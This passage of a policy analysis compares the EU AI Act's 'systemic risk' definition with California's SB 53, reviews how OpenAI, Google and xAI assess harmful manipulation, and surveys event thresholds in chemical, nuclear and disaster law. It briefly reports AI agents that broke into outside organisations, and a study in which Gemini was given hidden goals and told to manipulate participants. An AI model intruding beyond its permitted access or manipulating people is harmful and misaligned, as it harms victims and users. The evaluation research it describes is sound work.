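Signatories must always assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also use the five types and their examples to list other risks that their model could pose, analyse them, and decide which are systemic. For example, a company may consider risks to public mental health and conclude that its model poses none that are systemic.

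To help with that decision, the appendix separates essential characteristics from contributing ones. The essential characteristics are the three requirements of Article 3(65), restated almost word for word. The six contributing characteristics describe risks that:

- increase with a model's capabilities
- increase with its reach
- can materialise fast enough to outpace countermeasures
- can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions
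- are difficult or impossible to reverse
- allow a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm

Two of these, high velocity and what the Code calls "asymmetric impact", apply more readily to sudden events. A biological attack has both because it can develop quickly and needs only a few attackers, while a gradual rise in emotional dependence on chatbots has neither. Recital 110 similarly refers to "a particular event" that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city or community.

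But a slow risk can still qualify as systemic, because the contributing characteristics are not requirements. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm that is neither instantaneous nor irremediable can't justify a tracked category. Under the Code, the same harm lacks one or two of the contributing characteristics, which weakens the case for calling it systemic, but wide reach may compensate. The appendix doesn't specify how to weight the characteristics, so a company that preferred to concentrate on sudden disasters could weight velocity heavily and reach very little, and it would be hard to show that it had misapplied the Code.

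### The chatbot and fraud cases

Suppose everyone harmed in two of the earlier hypothetical cases lives in the EU. In the case of the chatbot that worsened delusions, the 82 deaths and serious injuries can be considered together, because the EU has no single-incident condition or list of conduct that would exclude them. The distress of the other 218 users can also count, since the Code's examples include public mental health.

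The developer's strongest argument would be that flattery is not an advanced capability and that older models also agreed with their users. A regulator could respond that only a recent model can remember a user's beliefs for months and elaborate on them convincingly. That response would be much stronger if tests showed that newer models worsened delusions more than older models did.

The developer could also argue that the impact was too small. If the chatbot had 100 million users in the EU, fewer than one in a million died or suffered a serious injury. The Act does not settle whether to judge significance by this rate or by the total of 82. The risk would probably meet the Act's condition on spread if the flaw were in the model, because every companion app built on it could have the same flaw, but it might not if the flaw came from one app's instructions.

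The Code defines harmful manipulation as a "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which probably doesn't cover a chatbot that agrees with one troubled user at a time. The developer would therefore have to identify this risk through its own analysis of public health, and could decide that it wasn't systemic.

The fraud case, in which a gang used a model to imitate relatives' voices and stole $1.2 billion from 300,000 people, fits the European definition better. The losses can be added together, and it doesn't matter that people directed the model, since recital 110 expressly covers intentional misuse.

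A small specialised program can clone a voice, so the developer could again dispute that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. But holding thousands of persuasive conversations at once, in a dozen languages, is much closer to what only advanced models can do. The sum is large but less than 0.01% of the EU's annual economic output, so even here it is open to argument whether the impact is "significant".

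The fraud might also count as harmful manipulation, because the Code's description covers deception and personalised targeting of "large populations". If so, every signatory has to assess the risk. A developer could reply that the gang wanted to take money from individuals rather than influence a population. Including the fraud is the slightly better reading, because the description doesn't require a political motive.

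### Is the definition too vague to apply?

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models might do, when it should identify the dangers it aims to prevent. A company can tell from the compute threshold of 10^25 operations that its model is covered, but not which harms to look for. He concludes that the concept gives companies and regulators too little guidance, not that these models should go unregulated.

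Carey also objects that the vagueness leaves developers to decide what "systemic risk" means. They have most of the expertise, and he expects them to favour risks they can measure with technical tests. As evidence, he cites the third draft of the Code, which moved fundamental rights to a list of risks for "potential consideration". Röttger and colleagues noted the same change for risks to democracy and non-discrimination.

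The final Code partly answers this objection by requiring signatories to draw on all five types of risk when they compile their lists. But the four risks they must always assess are still mainly ones developers already test for, with manipulation as the exception. Signatories also set their own limits on acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only in limited circumstances. If a provider decides that worsening delusions are not a systemic risk, the public may never learn of the decision or the reasons for it.

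The usual defense of a flexible term is that it can follow new evidence. The Code provides for this by requiring signatories to consider serious incidents, near misses, post-release monitoring and information from the AI Office, and to review their frameworks at least once a year. It also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that the available science can't yet fully assess. If a study in 2027 found that chatbots were raising suicide rates, European providers would have to reconsider their lists of risks, but those deaths still wouldn't fall within California's definition.

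One of Carey's own examples supports this reply. The EU once regulated the mesh size of fishing nets on the theory that sparing small fish would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned that theory because removing the largest fish left the stock genetically poorer. Carey uses the example to show how uncertain science gets written into law. But the problem was a precise rule based on a mistaken theory, and a duty to prevent significant damage to fish stocks would still have applied after the science changed.

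California's law is vague despite including figures, because it doesn't define "incident", "serious injury" or "material". But a developer can at least be sure that a risk to 20 people falls below California's threshold, which it can't be under the EU AI Act.

Carey's criticism is therefore stronger about the amount of harm than about the kind. The final Code is reasonably specific about which harms to consider, but two providers could in good faith reach opposite conclusions about whether the same 82 casualties were significant. That will make enforcement difficult, because the Commission can more easily penalise a company for never considering public mental health than for considering it and judging the harm too small.

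Carey also objects to the Act's distinction between models and the products built on them. Most duties about systemic risk apply to the model's provider, although a product's memory, personality and instructions may cause much of the harm. Signatories to the Code are asked to consider these features where they can reasonably foresee them, which works well for a company's own chatbot but less well for an app that another developer builds later.

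### What the Digital Omnibus changed

EU legislators did not clarify the definition of systemic risk when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies. It left Articles 3(64) and 3(65), the classification rules in Article 51 and the criteria in Annex XIII unchanged.

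Under the Omnibus, the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through a formal implementing act, and must instead publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. Its recital 41 states that these codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of conformity. CSET had described such a presumption as a strong incentive to sign. A company that follows Appendix 1 can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that it has complied.

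For chatbots that qualify as very large search engines, Recital 32 of the Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for examining the AI system, though the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. For ChatGPT's search function, officials would therefore look first at an assessment that must cover civic discourse, elections and mental well-being. The underlying model remains subject to the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65).

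The Commission can update the compute threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII without new legislation, as Carey explains, but it can't use that power to change essential parts of the Act. Changing the definition of systemic risk would almost certainly require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act again. California's yearly review also doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

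## How developers apply the EU definition to manipulation

The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk rarely covers because manipulation seldom kills people or destroys property. If the broader European definition changes what developers assess, the change should be easiest to see in how they handle manipulation. OpenAI, Google and xAI all now list the risk in public documents but treat it very differently. Google has a threshold for manipulation and has published a large experiment on it, while OpenAI has no threshold and prefers to look for manipulation after release.

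### One framework for two laws

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, serves as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. It uses "systemic risk" for both laws' terms. The definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion of property damage or loss, from a single incident.

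The word "including" makes California's figures only an example of severe harm, so harms such as election interference could also count. OpenAI, like several summaries of the law, omits serious injuries from the casualty figure. An attack that injured hundreds of people but killed few would presumably still count as severe harm, but the document doesn't define that term. The definition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can't apply here because it starts at thousands of casualties, far more than 51 deaths.

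OpenAI's framework covers only the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, a list that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "mandatory floor". OpenAI may have looked for other systemic risks, as the Code also requires, and found none. A chatbot that worsened delusions would not fit any of the framework's categories, although the EU definition could cover it.

OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations (coordinated and usually covert campaigns to sway opinion) and election interference. Each of the other three categories has three tiers of model capability. For example, a model in the top cyber tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Manipulation has no tiers, only a paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the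 probability and severity of harm for the other three categories, but not for manipulation.

OpenAI decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable by reviewing the tiers for each category and adding a safety margin. Without tiers for manipulation, no particular finding about it would require the company to hold a model back. The lack of tiers is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement to sort systemic risks into tiers.

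Still, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework only 13 months earlier, and the Code is probably why a related risk is back in a public framework. Its inclusion could also matter in California, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. OpenAI promises too little in the present wording for the state to penalise it for skipping a manipulation test. If it promised to test every new model, the state could do so, even though an election campaign full of fabricated videos would not be a catastrophic risk under state law.

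### Google's threshold and experiment

In the April 2026 version of its framework, Google keeps its threshold for manipulation and still calls it exploratory (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+*). Google now recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach this threshold. It also added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, though only for weapons and for a model's ability to act stealthily. A lower level for manipulation might suit a model that slightly harmed a great many people.

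*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, investing and health supplements. Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side, while the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges.

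The researchers always gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For half of the participants, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

Afterwards, participants rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus payment on their chosen investments. The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements so that nobody would be harmed.

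| Topic | Change in beliefs, compared with reading cards | Change in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Larger in both chat groups | More people willing to sign a petition; no significant difference in donations |
| Investing | Larger in both chat groups | More people staked their bonus; no significant difference in seeking advice |
| Health | More people switched sides if Gemini had manipulative instructions; without them, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did | No significant difference |

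In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. Yet participants in the two groups changed their minds about policy at similar rates, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A developer can count manipulative tactics without recruiting participants, but the count would be a poor guide to how much a model influences people.

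Akbulut and colleagues measured small effects partly because low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. A single-incident condition excludes this cumulative harm, but their results are far from an estimate of it. The researchers counted everyone who moved towards Gemini's position, including people convinced by a good argument. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the effect in one country is a poor predictor of the effect in another, and none of the three countries is in the EU.

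The experiment was also too small to detect some effects that would matter across a whole population. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each group on each topic had about 1,100 people. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), groups of that size are large enough to detect a rise from 10% of people changing their minds to about 14%. The chatbot in the earlier example changed 100,000 minds by shifting one person in 1,000. Detecting a shift that small, from 10% to 10.1%, would take about 1.4 million people in each group.

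Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, roughly twice as many as on cybersecurity. These pages include threat models, an assessment against the threshold and external testing. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on hacking and weapons but none on manipulation.

### Testing whether a model will agree to persuade

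xAI also assesses manipulation before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats it as a "dual-use" capability, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers outside the companies, tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, without being tricked into bypassing its safeguards.

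The model that Google had put through a 10,000-person experiment was also the one most willing to help an extremist. These results are compatible because Google measured how far Gemini changed people's minds when instructed to, while Kowal and colleagues measured whether it would try. Someone planning a propaganda campaign needs a model that does both, so a developer that ran only one of these tests could misjudge the risk.

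### What European officials have done

At the third meeting of a taskforce for the Code's signatories, on 27 March 2026, officials and companies discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios for testing, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. The examples included manipulation through chatbots, other applications and AI-generated content that reaches a wide audience.

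Google DeepMind (2026) says its threshold covers "direct human-AI interactions", in which the model itself manipulates people. Akbulut and colleagues did not test the use of a model to write material for an influence campaign, whereas OpenAI's examples are mostly such campaigns. Both companies can therefore say that they address harmful manipulation while concentrating on different dangers. A shared set of scenarios would make their assessments easier to compare.

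At the fourth meeting, on 17 July, the EU's AI Office explained how data on models' real-world use could contribute to risk assessments. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that such data "can complement pre-deployment evaluations". This supports OpenAI's interest in monitoring but doesn't justify skipping the evaluations.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 31 July, it named harmful manipulation among the systemic risks under the new rules and announced 38 more staff for the AI Office (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

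On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Those duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks, so the answers may well cover manipulation.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any enforcement step specifically about manipulation. Its first public test case concerns hacking. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations. The urgency of those intrusions and the short time so far, four months, may partly explain why hacking came first. But the intrusions also had known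 dates and victims, and the companies admitted what had happened. Even under a definition with no single-incident condition, officials will probably find it easier to start with a specific event than with a gradual change in public opinion.

The AI Office is also paying to develop its own methods. The EU AI Act Newsletter describes a €9.08 million tender with separate contracts for different systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The contractors' tasks include modelling risks, developing evaluation tools and writing a reference procedure for risk assessment. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that published the study by Kowal and colleagues, will carry out adversarial testing for the manipulation contract, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Once the Office has this procedure, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the subject is too new for tiers.

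### Can a developer assess influence operations before release?

OpenAI argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are "best addressed" by measures like monitoring after release, rather than by testing models beforehand. This argument has merit because a campaign's success depends on fake accounts, how social networks rank posts and what the audience already believes, none of which is part of the model. A request for 200 friendly comments about a candidate looks much the same whether it comes from a campaign volunteer or a foreign intelligence service. Investigators who can see many accounts over several weeks have a better chance of telling the two apart.

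But this is mainly an argument about how to reduce the risk, and the Code also requires companies to assess it. Hacking campaigns also depend on outside circumstances, including how well the victims defend themselves, but OpenAI still tests its models' hacking abilities before release and sorts them into three tiers. It could do something similar for influence operations by measuring whether a model agrees to help, how well it maintains hundreds of false identities, and how much its messages change readers' minds. The test by Kowal and colleagues already finds differences in whether models agree to help. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project to produce evidence relevant to the Code, also includes harmful manipulation requests in its model tests.

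Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI can see what a propagandist asks ChatGPT to write but usually can't see who reads it or whether they believe it. A developer can't monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Investigators may also find a campaign only after voters have been reading its posts for months.

A company can use both methods. Before OpenAI releases a model, it can use what it learned from monitoring the previous one. If investigators found that propagandists mainly used the current model to translate posts into less common languages, the company could test whether the next one did this better or more cheaply.

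OpenAI is probably right that no test before release can estimate how much harm influence operations will do. But this doesn't justify having no tiers for that risk, because OpenAI's tiers for other risks describe what a model can do and don't require a forecast of total harm.

Neither method works well for a slight, unintended influence on ordinary users, such as the effect of a political slant in a chatbot's answers. The effect could be too small for an experiment like Google's to detect, and investigators looking for misuse wouldn't find it because no user has broken a rule. A company with hundreds of millions of users could look for it by giving a new model to a random sample of them first and comparing their views with those of people still using the old one. Two groups of 1.4 million would together be less than 0.4% of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in late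 2025. But the company would have to persuade people in both groups to answer questions about their political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

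## Event thresholds in disaster, nuclear and industrial accident law

Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and disaster relief have used event thresholds for decades, and most of their figures are far lower than those in California's SB 53. EU governments must notify the European Commission of a major chemical accident that kills one person. In American nuclear law, five people in hospital can amount to "substantial damages". These thresholds have different purposes from SB 53's, so the lower figures alone don't show that SB 53's are too high. The older industries also have separate rules for harm that builds up slowly, such as limits on the radiation a worker may receive in a year.

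### Chemical accidents

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) is usually called Seveso III, after an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. It defines a major accident as an occurrence, such as a large emission, fire or explosion, that results from "uncontrolled developments" at a site and leads to serious danger to health or the environment. The definition has no casualty figure. The danger can be "immediate or delayed", so a leak that causes cancers 20 years later can qualify. Routine emissions from a well-run plant don't qualify, because they don't result from uncontrolled developments.

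An operator's duties before any accident depend on how much of each dangerous substance it keeps. An operator that exceeds a lower quantity must write a policy for preventing major accidents, and one that exceeds a higher quantity must also produce a safety report showing that it has identified possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures. These quantities resemble SB 53's compute threshold in that an inspector can check them before an accident happens.

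After a major accident, the operator must inform the national authority, which investigates. The national government must then notify the Commission within a year if the accident meets any one of the criteria in Annex VI, the European Union's *Criteria for the notification of a major accident to the Commission*. They include:

- a fire, explosion or leak involving at least 5% of the higher quantity
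- one death
- at least 24 hours in hospital for six people injured on the site, or for one person outside it
- evacuation or confinement for more than two hours, if the number of people multiplied by the hours is at least 500
- loss of drinking water, electricity, gas or telephone service for more than two hours, if the same calculation gives at least 1,000
- €2 million of property damage on the site, or €500,000 outside it

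Other criteria cover damage to habitats and effects in another country. Governments should also report near misses of particular technical interest.

Suppose a valve fails and 600 kilograms of toxic gas escape from a plant. The higher quantity for that gas is 20 tonnes, so the leak would have to reach one tonne to meet the 5% criterion. Four workers spend two nights in hospital, and the gas does €300,000 of damage to neighbouring property. None of this is enough to require notification. But the police also tell 150 residents to stay indoors for four hours, which makes 600 person-hours, so the government has to notify the Commission. If the police had lifted the order after three hours, the total would have been 450 person-hours and the leak would have met none of these criteria.

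Unlike SB 53's casualty threshold, the person-hours criterion adds together harms that are minor for each person. However, it counts confinement only if it lasts more than two hours, so 10,000 people staying indoors for 90 minutes (15,000 person-hours) would add nothing to the total. The criterion also applies to each accident separately. A plant that had ten leaks in a year, each causing 450 person-hours of confinement, would not meet it, even though the leaks caused 4,500 person-hours in total.

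### The nuclear event scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. An event that kills one person through radiation is at least Level 4. More than about three such deaths raise it to Level 5, and more than about 30 to Level 6. Level 7, the rating for Chernobyl, depends on how much radioactive material escapes.

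A high rating has no automatic legal effect. The scale exists to help experts explain events to the public, and the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, advises against using it to trigger an emergency response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event scale* says American plants don't have to use it.

When officials rate an event by the doses people received, they normally count only the dose from that event. The only exception is Level 1, the lowest rating, called an "anomaly", which applies when a worker's small doses add up to more than the legal limit for the year.

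Officials also have to decide how many events to rate. In March 2011, Japan's regulator gave three damaged reactors at Fukushima separate Level 5 ratings, but in April it combined them into one Level 7 event. Combining them had a limited effect on the rating, because by then the regulator estimated the total release at about 370,000 terabecquerels, and even a third of that would have exceeded the Level 7 threshold of around 50,000.

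### Extraordinary nuclear occurrences

American law has a separate threshold for compensation after a nuclear accident. If the NRC finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", claimants no longer have to prove that the plant's operator was negligent, but they still have to prove that the accident harmed them.

The criteria are in *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. There must first be a substantial release from an event "comprised of one or more related happenings", wording that resembles the nuclear treaties' definition of an incident. One way to meet this test is for somebody outside the site to have received, or to have been at risk of receiving, a whole-body dose above 20 rem. The release must also have caused, or be likely to cause, substantial damage outside the site, which means any of the following:

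- the death or hospitalisation of five or more people within 30 days, with clinical evidence of physical injury
- damage of at least $2.5 million to one person, or $5 million in total
- damage of at least $5,000 to each of 50 or more people, and at least $1 million in total

The last of these is unusual because it lowers the total required when the damage is spread among many people. A factory's loss of $1.2 million would not be enough by itself, but the same total spread among 100 households, at $12,000 each, would be. The losses must still come from one event. The regulation doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a household is less able than a factory to pay for a long negligence lawsuit.

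The best-known test of these criteria was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The NRC (1980) treated everything from 28 March to 9 May as a single accident and decided that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The highest dose anyone received was probably about 0.075 rem, far below the 20 rem criterion. Because the accident did not meet the release criterion, the commission made no finding on damage.

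By 2000, payments for damages and expenses had exceeded $70 million, mostly for the evacuation, according to Travers (2000), in *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*. That is more than 14 times the $5 million figure. Travers, then a senior NRC official, explained that Congress had expected a nuclear accident to involve a large release in a short time, rather than a long accident that caused anxiety and evacuations but little radiation exposure.

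Residents asked the NRC in 1979 to change the criteria, and it refused 21 years later. Public Citizen, the campaign group behind the request, reported the decision under the headline *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000). One commissioner agreed with the refusal but called the delay "embarrassing" in a published vote (NRC, 2000).

SB 53's conduct test could similarly exclude a costly AI incident. After Three Mile Island, the narrow definition harmed people less than it might have, because they could still seek compensation under ordinary law, and many received it.

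### Disaster relief

Under the Stafford Act, the president can declare a major disaster when a governor asks for help and the damage is more than the state can handle. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, advises the president, and one of its main considerations is the cost per state resident of public assistance, such as repairs to roads and public buildings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration* sets an indicator of $1 per resident, which FEMA adjusts every year for inflation.

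By fiscal year 2025 the indicator had reached $1.89 per resident for a state, and the county figure was $4.72, according to the Maryland Department of Emergency Management's *FEMA PA Thresholds and Indicators FFY2025*. Maryland has 6,177,224 residents, so its statewide figure was about $11.7 million.

Suppose a storm that year did $5 million of damage to public property in Garrett County, Maryland. The cost would be 81 cents per state resident, well below $1.89. But Garrett has only 28,806 residents, so the cost per county resident would be about $174, nearly 37 times the county figure. FEMA could recommend aid on that basis, because it also considers unusually concentrated damage.

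If two more storms struck other parts of Maryland within the year, each causing another $5 million of damage, no single storm would reach the statewide figure, but the three together would cost $15 million, or $2.43 per resident. When considering the third storm, FEMA would look at the state's disasters over the previous 12 months and how much of its own money the state had spent. For aid to individuals, states should supply their disaster history for the previous 24 months, and the regulation refers to the "cumulative effect of recent disasters".

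The look-back is weaker than an aggregation rule, because FEMA doesn't have to add the three sums and compare the total with the indicator. It still makes sense, because a state hit by a third storm has already spent money and effort on the first two. SB 53's severity threshold does not depend on events in the previous year.

FEMA measures the same kind of damage against a much higher threshold when deciding whether to recommend a larger federal share of the costs than when deciding whether to consider aid at all. The higher threshold is $189 per person for 2026, according to FEMA's *Notice of Adjustment of Statewide Per Capita Indicator* (2026). That is 100 times the 2025 figure for considering aid.

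The regulation also sets a minimum of $1 million per disaster, which FEMA (2020) said it had never increased. At $1.89 per resident, the minimum would affect only a state with fewer than about 529,000 residents, and none of the 50 states is that small. Inflation has made the minimum irrelevant to them, but the per-resident figure still matters because it is indexed.

### Terrorism insurance

The federal terrorism insurance programme that Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001 has thresholds for both single attacks and calendar years. The Treasury can certify an attack only if it causes more than $5 million in insured losses. The government then shares insurers' losses only if certified attacks cause more than $200 million in insured losses in a calendar year.

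Thirty attacks costing $8 million each would meet both thresholds, with a total of $240 million. Sixty attacks costing $4 million each would have the same total, but the Treasury couldn't certify any of them, so the programme would pay nothing. A threshold based on a yearly total can therefore exclude cumulative harm if each event must first reach a minimum. The AI agent's thefts in the earlier example would fall below a $5 million minimum if each were a separate event, because they averaged $27,500.

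### How SB 53's figures compare

| Threshold | People | Money | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Duties to assess, manage and disclose the risk |
| SB 53, injury after weight theft or loss of control | One killed or injured | None | Report to the state |
| Seveso III, major accident | No figure | No figure | Duties to prevent it, at sites with enough dangerous material |
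| Seveso III, Annex VI | One killed, or one to six in hospital | €500,000 or €2 million | Notification to the Commission |
| INES Level 4 | One killed by radiation | None | A public rating |
| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Five killed or in hospital | $1 million to $5 million | Easier claims for compensation |
| Stafford Act, fiscal 2025 | No figure | $1.89 per resident of the state | Support for a recommendation of federal aid |
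| Terrorism insurance | None | Over $5 million per attack and $200 million per year | Federal payments to insurers |

SB 53's figures for catastrophic risk are the highest in the table, but most of the other thresholds apply after an incident has happened. A low threshold makes sense for notification, because a report takes little effort and a small accident can reveal a fault that might later cause a large one. A low threshold could be more burdensome in a definition of risk, because a developer would have to consider many more scenarios in advance.

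Annex VI is therefore better compared with SB 53's incident reports, and catastrophic risk with Seveso III's definition of a major accident. California's threshold is high even by that comparison. A chemical plant's operator has to plan for an explosion that might kill three people, but a frontier developer doesn't have to plan for a foreseeable attack that would kill 40 and injure nobody else.

The chemical industry can draw on long experience of fires, explosions and leaks when it lists possible accidents. An AI developer's list is much more speculative, which is a reason to let the developer concentrate on the worst accidents, but a weaker reason to let it ignore smaller harms that have already occurred.

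### Small disasters and the losses they cause

Some event thresholds only determine what goes into a database. EM-DAT, an international disaster database based in Belgium, includes an event if it kills at least ten people, affects at least 100, or leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance, according to EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*.

PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* calls EM-DAT's thresholds arbitrary and gives the example of lightning killing nine people in a village of 90. If the village copes with help from its neighbours, the database leaves the event out, even though a tenth of the population has died. The article adds that small, frequent disasters can together do more damage than the large ones EM-DAT records, which a researcher could not check using EM-DAT alone.

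The UN's disaster office (UNDRR, formerly UNISDR) has tried to measure losses from disasters above and below a severity threshold. It uses "intensive risk" for the risk of severe, less frequent disasters. UNDRR's *Extensive disaster risk* (2017) defines extensive risk as the risk of "low-severity, high-frequency" events, which are mostly local floods, landslides and storms. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) classifies a disaster as intensive if it kills at least 30 people or destroys at least 600 houses, and as extensive if it does neither.

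The data come from national loss databases, which record disasters too small for EM-DAT. Many of these databases were built with a tool called DesInventar. The office's first global assessment, in 2009, used records from 12 Asian and Latin American countries and a slightly different cut-off. Fewer than 1% of the loss reports accounted for about 84% of deaths and 75% of destroyed homes, and small, frequent events accounted for the rest.

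A government that mainly wanted to prevent deaths would have good reason to concentrate on large disasters. But if it ignored everything below the cut-off, it would miss about a sixth of the deaths and a quarter of the destroyed homes, and PreventionWeb reports that deaths from extensive risks are increasing. These shares come from a limited set of countries, and small disasters are probably more likely to go unrecorded than large ones.

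Nobody can calculate a similar split for AI, because no public database counts small AI harms consistently. The proportions for floods and earthquakes are also a poor guide to the split for AI. AI policymakers could, however, adopt the method of recording losses below a threshold before deciding how much they matter.

### Limits on slow harm

The event rules for chemicals and radiation can leave out slow harm because other rules cover it. Seveso III requires an oil refinery in the EU to prepare for explosions, and the Industrial Emissions Directive requires it to have a permit that limits the pollution it releases in normal operation. Workplace rules also limit what its employees breathe. In the United States, for example, the limit for benzene, which can cause leukaemia, is an average of one part per million over an eight-hour shift.

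American regulations have long limited a nuclear worker's radiation dose to 5 rem a year and the dose to a member of the public from a licensed plant to 0.1 rem a year. Because these limits apply to the year's total, an operator can't comply by dividing a large exposure into many small ones.

The 20-rem criterion for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence is 200 times the yearly limit for the public. According to the regulation, ordinary safety limits include a large margin, so exceeding one wouldn't be expected to cause substantial injury. In 2000 Travers opposed lowering the criterion to 5 rem for much the same reason, since that is close to what a worker may receive in a normal year. A high event threshold is easier to defend when much lower limits already apply.

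Frontier AI law has only partial counterparts to these limits. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk can cover slow harms, and California's companion-chatbot law addresses suicide, but neither law sets a maximum rate of dangerous medical advice or of replies that encourage delusions. SB 53 has no equivalent of a yearly dose limit for harms below its catastrophic risk threshold.

Limits of this kind take time to develop, so it's fair not to expect precise ones from SB 53 yet. Experts recommended the first international radiation limits in 1934, almost 40 years after the discovery of X-rays, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. But regulators could set later radiation limits because people had measured exposures and tracked what happened to those exposed, and SB 53 doesn't require developers to collect comparable data on their users.

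### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that exposure to chemicals and radiation can be measured. A worker can wear a badge that records radiation, and an inspector can measure benzene in the air. Researchers have studied how disease risk changes with the dose, so regulators can set a limit even when nobody can prove which worker's cancer came from the plant.

A conversation with a chatbot has no equivalent unit. A regulator could count minutes, messages or flattering replies, but the same reply might harm one user and not another. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the number of manipulative tactics was a poor guide to persuasion. The comparison works better for harms that have a natural unit, such as money lost to fraud, or for errors that doctors can grade, such as a wrong drug dose.

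Tiny risks are hard to add up even when the dose can be measured. Radiation experts can multiply the average dose by the number of people exposed to get a collective dose. But the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice many governments follow, warns against using very small doses to large populations to predict a number of deaths, because the risk at such doses is too uncertain. Similarly, in the earlier medical-advice example, a developer that inferred 100 deaths from a handful of faulty answers would need to show that the inferred rate was real.

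Many of the older rules also concern accidents, whereas much of SB 53's list of conduct concerns crimes and attacks. INES doesn't cover deliberate attempts to expose people to radiation, and EM-DAT leaves out terrorism. Terrorism insurance is closer to SB 53 because it concerns attacks, but it covers only insured losses.

A nuclear accident also has a clearer boundary than an AI incident. At Three Mile Island, the NRC measured doses outside the site and could treat 9 May as the end of the accident because releases had fallen back within routine limits. It regarded any later release above those limits as a separate incident. A developer that corrected a model's dangerous medical advice could not date the end of the incident this way, because no law sets a normal rate of bad advice.

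## Laws that add small harms together

Several laws on bank outages, cyberattacks on public companies, hacking, consumer products and medical devices already add together events too small to matter individually. Their rules are firmer than the Stafford Act's look-back, under which FEMA considers a state's earlier disasters but doesn't have to add up the damage. Unlike the insurance and nuclear rules for counting occurrences, most of them apply to events that everyone agrees are separate.

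### Repeated failures with the same cause

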